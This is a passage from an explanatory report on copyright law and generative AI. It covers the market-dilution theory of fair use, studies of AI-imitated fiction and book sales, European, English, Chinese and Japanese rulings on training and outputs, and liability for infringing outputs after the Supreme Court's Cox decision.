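Chhabria's critics also object that no court had counted dilution before. He accepted this, but answered that no earlier technology could have caused dilution on such a scale, and that the Supreme Court wants fair use to account for significant changes in technology. The lack of precedent is therefore weaker evidence against counting dilution than it would be for an old kind of copying. *Ross* helps the plaintiffs somewhat, because Ross lost even though its search results contained no headnotes. But Ross was a single product that aimed to replace Westlaw, which is much closer to ordinary substitution than many unrelated novels would be.

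A more serious difficulty is that copyright belongs to individual authors, while dilution harms them collectively. A model trained on a million novels would write about as well if the developer had left out any one of them, so no novelist can easily show that the copying of her own book cost her anything. Chhabria could rely on *Campbell*, which requires courts to consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. That allows a judge to consider the copying of all the books together, but the judge must still find harm to the market for the plaintiff's own work.

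The theory would also treat similar authors differently. If two romance writers lost the same number of sales to generated books, only the one whose novels the developer copied would have a claim.

#### The constitutional objection

Edward Lee argues that the dilution theory is unconstitutional. The Constitution allows Congress to give authors exclusive rights in "their respective Writings", and a right to be free of competition from other people's writings would be hard to fit within those words. A challenge could also rely on free speech, since the Supreme Court has treated fair use and the freedom to use ideas as safeguards that help reconcile copyright with the First Amendment.

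Chhabria's version of the theory avoids much of this objection. The generated novels would remain lawful to sell. The developer would be liable only for making copies, which Congress has the power to regulate, and Chhabria expected that it would usually just have to pay for a licence. The objection would be stronger if a court awarded damages for every sale an author lost to a non-infringing book, because the author would then be collecting money on other people's ideas.

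#### Could the rule reach human authors?

Kang quotes another warning from the Authors Alliance brief, that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". Most writers need not worry, since they only read other people's books, but some copy them for research. A novelist might scan forty thrillers to search for how other writers handle an interrogation, and then write an original thriller. Under *Google Books* she has a good fair use defence. But if non-infringing competition counts as harm, the forty authors could cite her new book against her.

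Chhabria would answer that one novelist causes too little competition to matter. The *Campbell* test weakens that answer because a court would have to imagine every thriller writer doing the same. The court could still find the effect small because people write slowly, but its judgment would then depend on how many books a copier can produce, and no statute sets a limit. The same uncertainty would affect a publisher whose staff use AI to write a few books a year.

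#### Sag's middle position

Sag has moved somewhat towards the plaintiffs on this point. Chhabria cited a 2024 article by Sag for the view that a model's outputs count as market harm only if they infringe. In his brief to Stein, Sag still says that individual rights are "a poor fit" for the speculative, collective harms called dilution, but he accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances.

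The word "expressive" suggests a narrower test than Chhabria's. It would consider whether new books replace what a particular author's writing gives her readers and disregard the general crowding of a genre. Under this test, thousands of assorted sea stories would not count against the developer of a general model. A company that trained a model on one novelist's complete works to sell new books to her readers would be in a much worse position, even if no sentence in those books was hers. The test has the advantage of tying the harm to an identifiable work or author, but the new books may share only a style with the originals, and copyright does not protect style.

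### Do readers prefer machine imitations?

Chhabria assumed that well-known authors with a distinctive voice would lose few readers to AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested part of that assumption. They chose 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and asked people from leading US creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in each author's style. They gave three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) the same instructions and sample passages.

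The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 living authors, which means they trained the existing model further on a narrow set of texts. They bought each author's complete works and made a separate model for each author. They checked that the resulting passages did not repeat the books word for word. Twenty-eight trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one written by a human and one generated, without knowing which was which.

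The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The percentages for the prompted models are converted from the odds ratios the researchers reported.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
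| General readers | Better written? | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference and strengthened the general readers' preference for AI. Tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the human writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 does not cover the work of turning raw output into a coherent novel.

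*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion study, concludes that such results contradict Chhabria's assumption about distinctive authors. The results weaken that assumption, but they don't measure demand for those authors' books. Readers chose between two imitations, one by a machine and one by a writing student. They could not choose the real author's next novel, and nobody had to pay. Someone who prefers a generated page in Rushdie's style to a student's attempt may still want to buy Rushdie's books. Many readers also care whether a person wrote a book, and a blind test cannot measure that preference.

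The results are more useful against a company that fine-tunes a model on one author than against the developer of a general model. Chakrabarty and colleagues likewise argue that fine-tuning a model on an author's works to imitate her should not be fair use, and concede that general models have a stronger defence. The models in the experiment are now several generations old, so prompting alone may well produce better imitations today.

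### What has happened to book sales?

Generated books are now numerous enough to affect a market. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that the number of new releases almost tripled after 2022. Books that a detector flagged as AI-written, based on a 1,000-word preview, had lower ratings and weaker sales than human-written ones. This suggests that most generated books are poor substitutes for any given human book, but it does not show whether their combined volume reduces other authors' sales.

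Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to measure that effect. They took a random sample of 14,419 self-published genre novels that appeared on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, and ran the full text of each through an AI detector called Pangram. A large publisher supplied daily sales figures up to June 2026. The researchers classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of its passages.

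Such books made up 20 per cent of the sample but earned only 11.3 per cent of the revenue from advance orders and the first 90 days after release. Their share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. A few did very well, and the highest earner brought in $643,000, before Amazon's share, from 80,431 sales.

The researchers also report that the number of books with sales in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. These figures are weaker evidence of dilution than they look, because the sample contains no book released before 2023 and so starts almost empty and fills up over time. Older titles often keep selling a few copies, which would make the number of selling books grow faster than revenue even if nobody used AI.

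Comparing launch periods avoids that problem. Revenue per selling book was lower for books released in 2025 than for those released in 2023 in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven, so the arrival of low-earning AI books does not fully explain the decline. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where revenue per book without AI text rose by 35 per cent. AI text had appeared latest in that genre and was least common there.

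Dilution would produce that pattern, but so could other causes. Readers may have become keener on fantasy, and human authors may have published more competing books in the other genres. The researchers describe their comparisons as associational, so they do not establish cause. Their measure also counts any passage the detector did not label as human-written, which may include passages a person wrote and then revised with AI.

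The study also measured how much of the books' text consisted of phrases that appear in only a handful of earlier books and nowhere in a large collection of web text. Among the 50 top-selling titles in each group, these phrases covered 45 per cent of the text in books with substantial AI text and 37.7 per cent in books with none. In award-winning fiction, the figure was 19.1 per cent. A novel can share many short, rare phrases with earlier books without infringing any of them, and the researchers say that their measure cannot show copying from a particular title.

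As evidence in court, the study mainly addresses Chhabria's third question, about lost sales, and only for self-published genre fiction as a whole. It does not identify which company's model helped write each book, so it cannot show that OpenAI's or Meta's did. It also does not estimate how many of the books would exist if developers had not trained on copyrighted novels, or measure sales of the plaintiffs' own works. The proposed class of authors suing OpenAI includes George R. R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, whose readers may behave quite differently from people looking for an inexpensive romance by a new writer.

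On 6 October 2026, Stein barred the authors suing OpenAI from relying on the study and struck their expert's supplemental report, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). OpenAI and Microsoft had alleged that the plaintiffs' lawyers funded the study, which the plaintiffs and the researchers denied in sworn statements. The plaintiffs had already said they would not rely on it and did not oppose the motion, so Stein did not resolve the funding dispute or decide whether the findings were sound. His order did not affect other evidence of market harm.

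Chakrabarty and colleagues expect similar effects in music, stock images and short-form writing, where production is cheap and attention is limited, but they did not test those markets. News may be a better test of the theory. Sag says in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that Stein's ruling will be the first anywhere on whether training on news publishers' work is fair use. Chhabria thought news was especially vulnerable, and a publisher may find it easier than a novelist to connect lost readers with particular articles. If a chatbot reports this morning's bridge closure, it must have obtained somebody's account of it today. But the lost readers would then be connected with the article the chatbot fetched, not with the millions of old articles in its training data, so the evidence would help the publisher more against the chatbot's search feature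 than against the training of the model.

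## How do countries without fair use draw the line?

Section 107 requires Judge Stein to weigh a use's effect on the market but does not list which effects count, so he can accept or reject market dilution. Judges in most other countries have no such open test, though Israel, Singapore and South Korea have adopted one based on the American model. In countries without one, a court first decides whether the defendant reproduced or adapted protected expression. If so, even a use with a new purpose infringes unless it fits a statutory exception, such as one for quotation, parody or automated text analysis.

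The European Union (EU) lists its copyright exceptions mainly in two directives. The first, from 2001, allows member states to excuse uses such as quotation, caricature, parody and pastiche, and the second, from 2019, adds text and data mining. A "three-step test" limits all of these exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice its owner's interests. Harm to the market therefore matters in Europe too, but as a limit on these exceptions.

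### Text and data mining

Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, quotes the 2019 directive's definition of mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns and correlations. Maciej Szpunar is an Advocate General, who proposes rulings to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Article 3 of the directive allows research organisations, libraries and museums to copy works for mining in scientific research. Article 4 extends this to everyone, including companies, if they have lawful access to the work and its owner has not opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be a notice that machines can read.

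EU legislators agreed on this wording before chatbots became popular, and Verfassungsblog (2025) described a continuing debate about whether the exceptions cover generative models. Training finds patterns in text, so it fits the definition. The main objection is that counting how often novels mention lighthouses produces information about novels, whereas training a generative model produces a machine that can write them.

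### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

The first major European ruling on these questions concerned song lyrics. GEMA, the German society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued OpenAI in Munich over nine well-known German songs. They included Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. When users asked for the lyrics with simple prompts, ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word.

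On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA. It held that the outputs infringed because a reader could still recognise the original elements of the lyrics in them. OpenAI argued that its users had produced the outputs, but the court disagreed. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court reasoned that the prompts were simple, so the content came from the models, and that OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and was responsible for what they memorised.

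The court also held that the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained copies of the lyrics. US courts have not decided whether weights can contain copies, but European law gives copyright owners some support for that argument. The 2001 directive covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part", whether direct or indirect, temporary or permanent. Under that wording, it does not matter that nobody could find the lyrics by reading the weights, as long as the model reliably outputs them.

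OpenAI relied on the mining exception. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court applied it to the copies a developer makes while assembling its training data, but not to training the model. According to Conventus Law, the exception covers copies that analysis requires, such as format conversions and back-ups, and a copy that remains inside the finished model is not needed for the analysis.

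*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post by critics of the ruling, argues that the court treated statistical representations as fixed copies and so undermined the exception. The complaint about the exception is the stronger one, because a developer usually cannot tell before training which works a model will memorise. It may rely on the exception in good faith and lose its protection because of memorisation it did not intend. The objection to treating the representations as copies is weaker on these facts. The model produced the lyrics in response to simple requests, and a model that reproduces a work so easily would probably contain a copy even under the functional test that Lemley and Cooper propose.

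The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, to disclose information and to pay damages. It rejected one claim by GEMA, that crediting altered lyrics to the original authors, as ChatGPT had sometimes done, violated their personality rights, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

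### *GEMA v. Suno*

GEMA's second case concerned music as well as words. Suno, an American company that generates songs from text prompts, did not dispute that it had trained its model on the six works at issue, including "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young". CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* reports that Suno had ripped them from YouTube streams.

Suno argued that nobody could recognise the works in its outputs, that its model held only mathematical patterns, and that GEMA's own prompts caused any resemblance. On 31 July 2026 the same Munich court again ruled largely for GEMA. According to CMS, it found that storing the songs in the model infringed the reproduction right, and that supplying them to users infringed the right of making them available to the public. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* stresses that relatively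 simple prompts were enough to reproduce the works. This limits the ruling, because a song that merely sounds like 1980s synth-pop does not reproduce a particular work.

More unusually, the court also ruled on Suno's training in the United States. Suno argued that US fair use protected it and that a German court had no jurisdiction to decide the point. According to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, the court found a breach of both US and German law. The ruling does not bind American courts on fair use, but it shows that foreign courts may also judge what a developer does in America. The court ordered Suno to stop using the songs and to disclose its revenue from them. When JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reported the decision, the court had not yet set the damages and GEMA could not yet enforce the judgment.

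### *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result about a model's weights. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over the image model Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. The court therefore did not have to consider how English law treats commercial training, although the UK's own mining exception covers only non-commercial research.

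Getty's remaining claim was for secondary infringement. The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 makes it unlawful to import or distribute an "article" while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the downloadable model was such an article. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that an article can be intangible, so a file of weights could qualify. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it had never stored or reproduced Getty's photographs. Training on the photographs had changed the weights without storing the photographs in them. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

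The English and German rulings conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA showed that the model reproduced the lyrics almost word for word. Getty argued that it only had to show that making the model would have infringed if Stability had done it in the UK, and did not try to prove that Stable Diffusion had stored particular photographs. An English judge given evidence like the *Harry Potter* extraction could decide differently without contradicting *Getty*. Still, Lemley and Cooper are right that the two decisions brought the status of the model itself into dispute, after years in which courts had mostly considered training and outputs.

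### *Like Company v. Google*

The CJEU's first generative AI case involves Like Company, which runs Hungarian websites, including a free, ad-funded one about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Somebody later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the answer described a pool 25 metres long and 5 metres deep and reported objections from critics, none of which was in the article.

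Like Company based its claim on the right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the article. The Budapest court asked the CJEU whether training a model, or answering a user in this way, can infringe that right.

CJEU's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026) summarises the opinion Szpunar gave on 3 November 2026. The right protects the form in which an article tells the news, not the facts. When a chatbot fetches an article and builds an answer from it, Szpunar thinks it can infringe the reproduction right either by reaching the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, or by reusing its form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. He thinks the chatbot also makes the article available to the public if its answers systematically reuse the form in this way.

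The second route combines two questions that American law separates: whether expression was copied and whether the publisher lost readers. Szpunar would find infringement only if both had happened. If a chatbot reports the bridge closure in its own words, its answer may be lawful even if it fully satisfies the reader. If it closely follows the reporter's description of the inspector, changing the words may not avoid infringement. But borrowing one sentence would probably not infringe the publisher's right, because the reader would still want the rest of the article.

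Szpunar thought the dolphin summary itself probably did not infringe. He also rejected Google's argument that a publisher who puts articles online without a paywall implicitly agrees to this use.

Szpunar advised the CJEU not to answer the questions about training, since nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, but he answered them anyway for completeness. In his view, training involves reproduction, but the mining exception generally permits it. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the limits: a developer may not collect works from obvious pirate sites or get round technical protection, and it must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts opt-outs made through robots.txt, a file that website owners use to specify what automated visitors may collect.

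On this view, Anthropic's pirated library would have been a problem in Europe whatever its purpose, and Suno's stream-ripping probably would be too. A developer who copied openly available articles and respected every opt-out would be safe at the training stage. That is more generous than the Munich court's position, but the two are partly compatible if the exception covers copying during training and not copies that remain afterwards. The opinion does not bind the CJEU, whose judges have only begun to deliberate. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, had urged them to be cautious. A ruling on the press publishers' right would not settle how ordinary copyright applies to a novel or a song.

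### Pastiche

If a court finds recognisable expression in an output, the user's best defence in Europe may be pastiche. The CJEU defined pastiche on 14 April 2026, in a dispute more than twenty years old. The German band Kraftwerk recorded "Metall auf Metall" in 1977. In 1997 the producer Moses Pelham looped about two seconds of its rhythm under a hip-hop song, "Nur mir".

The CJEU's *Press Release No 50/26* (2026) defines a pastiche as a work that evokes an existing one, is noticeably different from it, and uses some of its protected elements to engage in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with it. That dialogue can be an open imitation of the earlier work's style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. The court added that the exception does not cover every creative reuse, and that it excludes hidden imitation and plagiarism. German courts still have to apply the definition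 to "Nur mir".

The EU exception is wider than US fair use in that it can cover tributes. After *Warhol*, a tribute usually lacks a good justification for copying under US law. The Dr. Seuss and *Star Trek* mash-up that lost in *ComicMix* openly imitated Seuss's style and was plainly different from his book, so its creators would have had a serious argument in a German or French court. The mash-up would still have had to pass the three-step test, and it might have failed because it was aimed at Seuss's own graduation-gift market.

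European law also defines parody more broadly than US law. In *Deckmyn* (2014), the CJEU held that a parody must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it and be humorous or mocking, but need not mock the work it borrows from. The writer who reused the lighthouse keeper to attack immigration policy would have a weak case under *Warhol*, but a funny version could qualify as a parody in Europe.

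The definition also suits generated works, perhaps without the judges having planned it, because a defendant does not have to prove that he intended a pastiche. It is enough that someone who knows the original would recognise the work as one. A court therefore need not decide whether a model can intend anything, or what the user meant by a short prompt. But many outputs would fail the test because they have no recognisable dialogue with the original. ChatGPT's near-copies of "Atemlos" were not noticeably different from the song, and a picture of Yoda with a lightsaber only depicts the character again.

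### The Ultraman cases in China

China's Copyright Law also lists permitted uses, and Chinese courts were among the first to rule on AI-generated characters. The two leading cases involve Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero, and the Shanghai company that held the Chinese rights to the character.

In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a website that sold AI image generation to its members. The site passed requests to another company's model and had not trained one itself. When the rights holder tested the site, it generated close likenesses of the character Ultraman and altered versions, including one with long hair. The court held that the close likenesses infringed the reproduction right, and that the altered versions, which kept the character's distinctive features and added new ones, infringed the right of adaptation.

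The judges ordered the site to filter its prompts so that ordinary requests would no longer produce Ultraman. They refused to order it to delete training data, because the site had none. They also found that it had neglected its duties to give rights holders a way to complain, to warn users not to infringe and to label its pictures as AI-generated. The damages were only 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400, partly because the site had acted quickly once the case began.

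Later that year, the Hangzhou Internet Court heard a case against a platform whose users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman and used them to train small add-on models, which they shared so that anyone could generate him in new poses. The court treated the users as the direct infringers and held the platform liable for helping them. It considered how the platform made money, how famous Ultraman was, how obvious the infringement was on the platform's pages, and what the platform could have done to prevent it. An appeal court upheld the decision in December 2024, with damages of 30,000 yuan.

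Once both courts had found Ultraman's protected features in the pictures, the argument was about who was responsible and what precautions they should have taken. Neither court spent much effort on whether long hair gave him a new meaning. The cases offer little guidance on outputs that are harder to judge, because nobody in them claimed to be commenting on Ultraman.

### Japan's test of enjoyment

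Japan has one of the most permissive rules on AI training. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, permits any necessary use of a work if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it nor to let others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as one example. Commercial developers can rely on the exception, and copyright owners have no general right to opt out. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner, given the nature of the work and the way it is used.

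The idea is close to the American cases on technical copying, because a computer that counts words in a novel does not enjoy it. But a developer may have two purposes. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, addressed this in guidance it adopted in March 2024. Article 30-4 does not protect training a model on a few works so that it will reproduce their creative expression, because the developer also intends people to enjoy that expression. Imitating only a style is different, since style is an idea. The guidance would therefore treat a model tuned to output the heron Pilchard less favourably than one tuned to paint soft orange skies.

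Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act does not protect an infringing output. Japanese courts consider whether the later work is similar to the earlier one in its creative expression and whether it depends on it, a requirement roughly equivalent to access in US law. Under guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, a court would normally presume dependence if the developer had trained the model on the earlier work, even if the user had never heard of that work.

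In August 2026 Japan added a code of principles for generative AI. The government's draft of late 2025 asked companies to disclose information about their models and training data, and to comply with each principle or explain why they had not. Such a code does not change Article 30-4 or make an output lawful. It could help copyright owners obtain evidence, because an illustrator cannot easily use the presumption if she cannot find out whether a model was trained on her work.

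### One altered picture in five legal systems

Suppose a user generates a picture of Pilchard with long hair and a pink diving helmet. The character is still recognisable, but no such picture exists in the studio's films. Whether this is allowed depends on what the user does with the picture.

| Legal system | Sold as a bedroom poster | Published as a tribute or a joke |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Infringes | Can be lawful as parody or pastiche |
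| England | Infringes if it takes a substantial part | Can be lawful if it is also "fair dealing" |
| China | Infringes as an adaptation | No exception names parody or pastiche |
| Japan | Infringes if similar and dependent | No exception names parody or pastiche |
| United States | Infringes and is unlikely to be fair use | A parody of Pilchard is usually fair, a tribute usually is not |

The first column hardly varies. Adding long hair does not excuse the seller in any of these systems, and a picture that shares only Pilchard's style would be lawful in all of them. The systems differ in the second column. Europe's list of exceptions leaves more room for playful uses than American fair use does, and Japan's and China's lists leave less. A person who generates the picture for her own wall may also have a private-use exception in Japan or China, but a company that sells the service generally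 cannot rely on that exception.

The burden of proof is divided similarly too. The studio has to show that the picture takes protected expression and that this expression came from its character. The defendant then has to show that an exception applies. The studio's task is easy for a famous character, and the Guangzhou court inferred access from Ultraman's wide availability. For an obscure work, the burden of proof can decide the case. Getty could not show that the training took place in the UK, and Like Company had no evidence that Google had trained on its articles. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and Szpunar pointed to this requirement when he considered how owners could check that developers had respected their opt-outs. However, a summary may name a website without showing whether a particular article was in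 the data.

#### Is the closed list clearer?

A developer training a model in Japan, or in the EU if the CJEU follows Szpunar, does not have to persuade a judge that its purpose is transformative or wait for economists to estimate market dilution. Copyright owners in the EU can also opt out in advance, which American law does not offer. But specific statutory exceptions are less flexible than fair use. A useful form of copying that no legislature foresaw has no defence until the legislature amends the statute, whereas Google could defend its book search under a law written in 1976.

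In countries without fair use, much of the dispute over outputs remains, under different legal tests. Lawyers in Munich argued about whether lyrics were "recognisable", which is close to the question of substantial similarity in New York. It may be as hard to predict whether a court will call a mash-up a "dialogue" with its sources as whether it will find a distinct purpose. The lists of exceptions also contain vague standards. A Japanese court may have to decide what prejudice is "unreasonable", and a European one what counts as "normal exploitation". The rules on training are clearer but still leave uncertainty. Under the Munich rulings, a European developer can check before training that it has lawful access and that nobody has opted out, but it will learn only afterwards whether the finished model contains a copy.

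## Who is liable for infringing outputs, and can the law be enforced at this volume?

When a chatbot prints a song lyric, the user has asked for the words, but the company built and runs the system that produced them. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible because the prompts were simple and the lyrics came from its models. US courts have not yet settled who is responsible. Under US law, a company can be directly liable for copies it made itself, or secondarily liable for copies someone else made. This distinction has mattered much more since the Supreme Court narrowed secondary liability in March 2026.

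### Who makes the copy?

People can infringe copyright without meaning to, but a direct infringer must at least have done the copying. Lawyers call this requirement volitional conduct, though it is closer to causation than to will. It goes back to a 1995 California case, *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom*, in which a user posted Scientology texts to an online discussion group and an internet provider's computers copied them automatically. The judge held that the provider had not directly infringed, because its machines did the same with every message. In 2008 the Second Circuit reasoned similarly about a cable company's remote video recorder, finding that the customer who pressed "record" made the copy, even though the company owned the machines and kept them in its own building.

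Anthropic relies on this idea in the lyrics case when it argues that whoever prompts Claude is the direct infringer. By Anthropic's account in PayAuthors, the publishers dropped their secondary liability claims the night before Anthropic filed its brief, so if Judge Lee agrees that only the users made the copies, the publishers will have no claim over outputs left in that suit.

Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Anthropic, rather than its users, is responsible when Claude reproduces the publishers' lyrics. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a defendant acts volitionally if it exercised control over the copying, selected the material or instigated the copying. The publishers say that Anthropic selected the lyrics when it put them in its training data, and that Claude printed their lyrics in response to dozens of prompts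 that had not directly asked for them. They argue that blaming the users would "penalize those users for infringements they never requested and could not control". In August 2026, according to PayAuthors, they also argued that Anthropic's guardrails show that it controls what Claude produces.

The point about selection is the stronger of the two. A video recorder is empty until the customer chooses a programme, whereas Claude can supply a lyric that the user has never seen. Anthropic can reply that it gathered billions of documents and chose no song in particular. The point about guardrails is too broad, because any website that removes unlawful posts has that kind of control, and the Ninth Circuit does not count control that comes merely from running a site. Accepting the point would also penalise companies for adding filters. The publishers had relied on the guardrails before. Music Business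 Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers’ copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion* reports that in October 2025 Lee let them pursue claims that Anthropic was responsible for lyrics its users generated. She took the guardrails as a sign that Anthropic knew what users were doing.

A sensible rule would depend on what the user contributed. Someone who pastes in a chapter of the lighthouse novel and asks for a clean copy has supplied the text and caused the copying. The company is the more natural defendant when a user types "videogame, plumber" and receives Mario, because the user supplied almost nothing. A request for the full lyrics of a named song is harder, because the user chose the song and the company supplied the words. A court could hold both the user and the company liable, since the Copyright Act does not require it to choose between them.

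Anthropic objects that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs. In response, the publishers cite cases in which courts treated a copy delivered to a copyright owner's investigator as an infringement.

The requirement also protects executives. In their second suit, the publishers accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of direct infringement through torrenting, a method of sharing files. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit* (2026), his lawyers replied that nearly 200 paragraphs described copying by other people and none described copying by him. They said the allegations amounted at most to contributory infringement, a form of secondary liability.

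### Secondary liability after *Cox*

Record companies notified Cox Communications, an internet provider, that particular subscribers were sharing music illegally, and Cox kept many of them connected. In 2019 a jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion. An appeals court later set aside the sum but still held Cox liable for contributing to its customers' infringement.

The Supreme Court reversed that finding on 25 March 2026. *In Vacating $1 Billion Judgment, the Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement* (Rzonca, Jacobs and Simler, 2026) explains that a provider is now contributorily liable only if it induced the infringement through specific acts or offered a service tailored to infringement, with no commercially significant lawful use. Mondaq's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* notes that knowing customers will use a service to infringe is not enough. The Court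 found no evidence that Cox had marketed its service for infringement.

Before *Cox*, copyright owners could often rely on "material contribution", the theory that a company is liable if it knows of infringement and keeps providing substantial help. News publishers brought such a claim over ChatGPT's users, and Judge Stein let it proceed in 2025. After *Cox*, *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* dropped it. Stein dismissed it permanently and refused to let them add new contributory theories against Microsoft, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The ruling did not cover their direct infringement claims.

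Secondary liability still exists after *Cox*. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026) describes a later decision in which the court recognised two kinds, contributory and vicarious, and treated inducement as one way of proving contributory liability. A company is vicariously liable if it had the ability to stop the infringement and profited directly from it. The ability to stop infringement fits an AI company better than an internet provider, because the AI company can filter what its model produces. Direct profit is harder to prove when every customer pays the same subscription, because the copyright owner would have to show that the chance to get infringing material attracts customers.

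One contributory infringement claim against an AI company has survived a motion to dismiss since *Cox*. It concerns NVIDIA's NeMo Megatron, a toolkit for building language models. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that the toolkit allegedly included scripts that found and downloaded The Pile, a dataset containing the plaintiffs' books. NVIDIA compared its toolkit to Cox's internet service, but the court focused on the scripts instead of the whole toolkit and let the claim continue. A product with many lawful uses may therefore expose its maker to liability for one feature.

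### The studios' claim against Midjourney

In July 2026, Midjourney relied on *Cox* to seek judgment on the film studios' contributory infringement claim. It argued that a provider is not liable merely because some users use its service to infringe, and that the studios had alleged no "affirmative encouragement", according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) adds that Midjourney denied displaying copyrighted material or encouraging users to produce it. The studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). No ruling on the motion had appeared by early December 2026.

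The studios would struggle to show that Midjourney is tailored to infringement, since people also use it for original art and design. Farella Braun + Martel's *These Aren't the Droids You're Looking For* compares this argument to the Supreme Court's 1984 ruling that protected the makers of video recorders. The firm also notes that the studios' case centres on the lack of controls over what users generate. After *Cox*, failing to add controls probably doesn't amount to inducement by itself. The studios need evidence that Midjourney promoted the infringing use, for example by using pictures of their characters to attract subscribers. Their complaint cites such pictures in the site's public gallery, but Midjourney can respond that users made them.

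Even if Midjourney wins the motion, the studios keep their claim that it directly reproduces, displays and distributes their characters. Radel-Cormann (2025), in *[US] Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* describes this claim separately from the secondary claim. The direct claim is also stronger, because Midjourney's own computers generate the picture of Yoda, whereas Cox carried files that its subscribers already had.

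That reasoning works less well against a company that publishes its model's weights and lets others run it. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), Judge Orrick said that whether the artists had a direct claim or an inducement claim depended on how Stable Diffusion works and how people other than Stability use it (quoted in IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case*, 2024). He also found it plausible that Runway, another developer, had induced infringement (Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability*, 2024). *Cox* still allows inducement claims, but a developer who releases weights openly and doesn't promote infringing uses now has a good defence against liability for what other people generate. The developer may still be liable for the weights themselves if they contain copies.

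### Damages depend on works, not copies

A copyright owner who wins can claim her losses and the infringer's profits, or choose statutory damages instead. The Copyright Act sets these at $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, however many copies were made, and allows up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. A company whose chatbot printed the lighthouse novel for a million people would therefore owe at most $150,000, while one whose chatbot printed 60,000 different novels once each would owe at least $45 million.

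The table applies these amounts to four groups of works. It assumes that the defendant loses on every work and that each counts separately.

| Dispute | Works | Minimum | Maximum if not wilful | Maximum if wilful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
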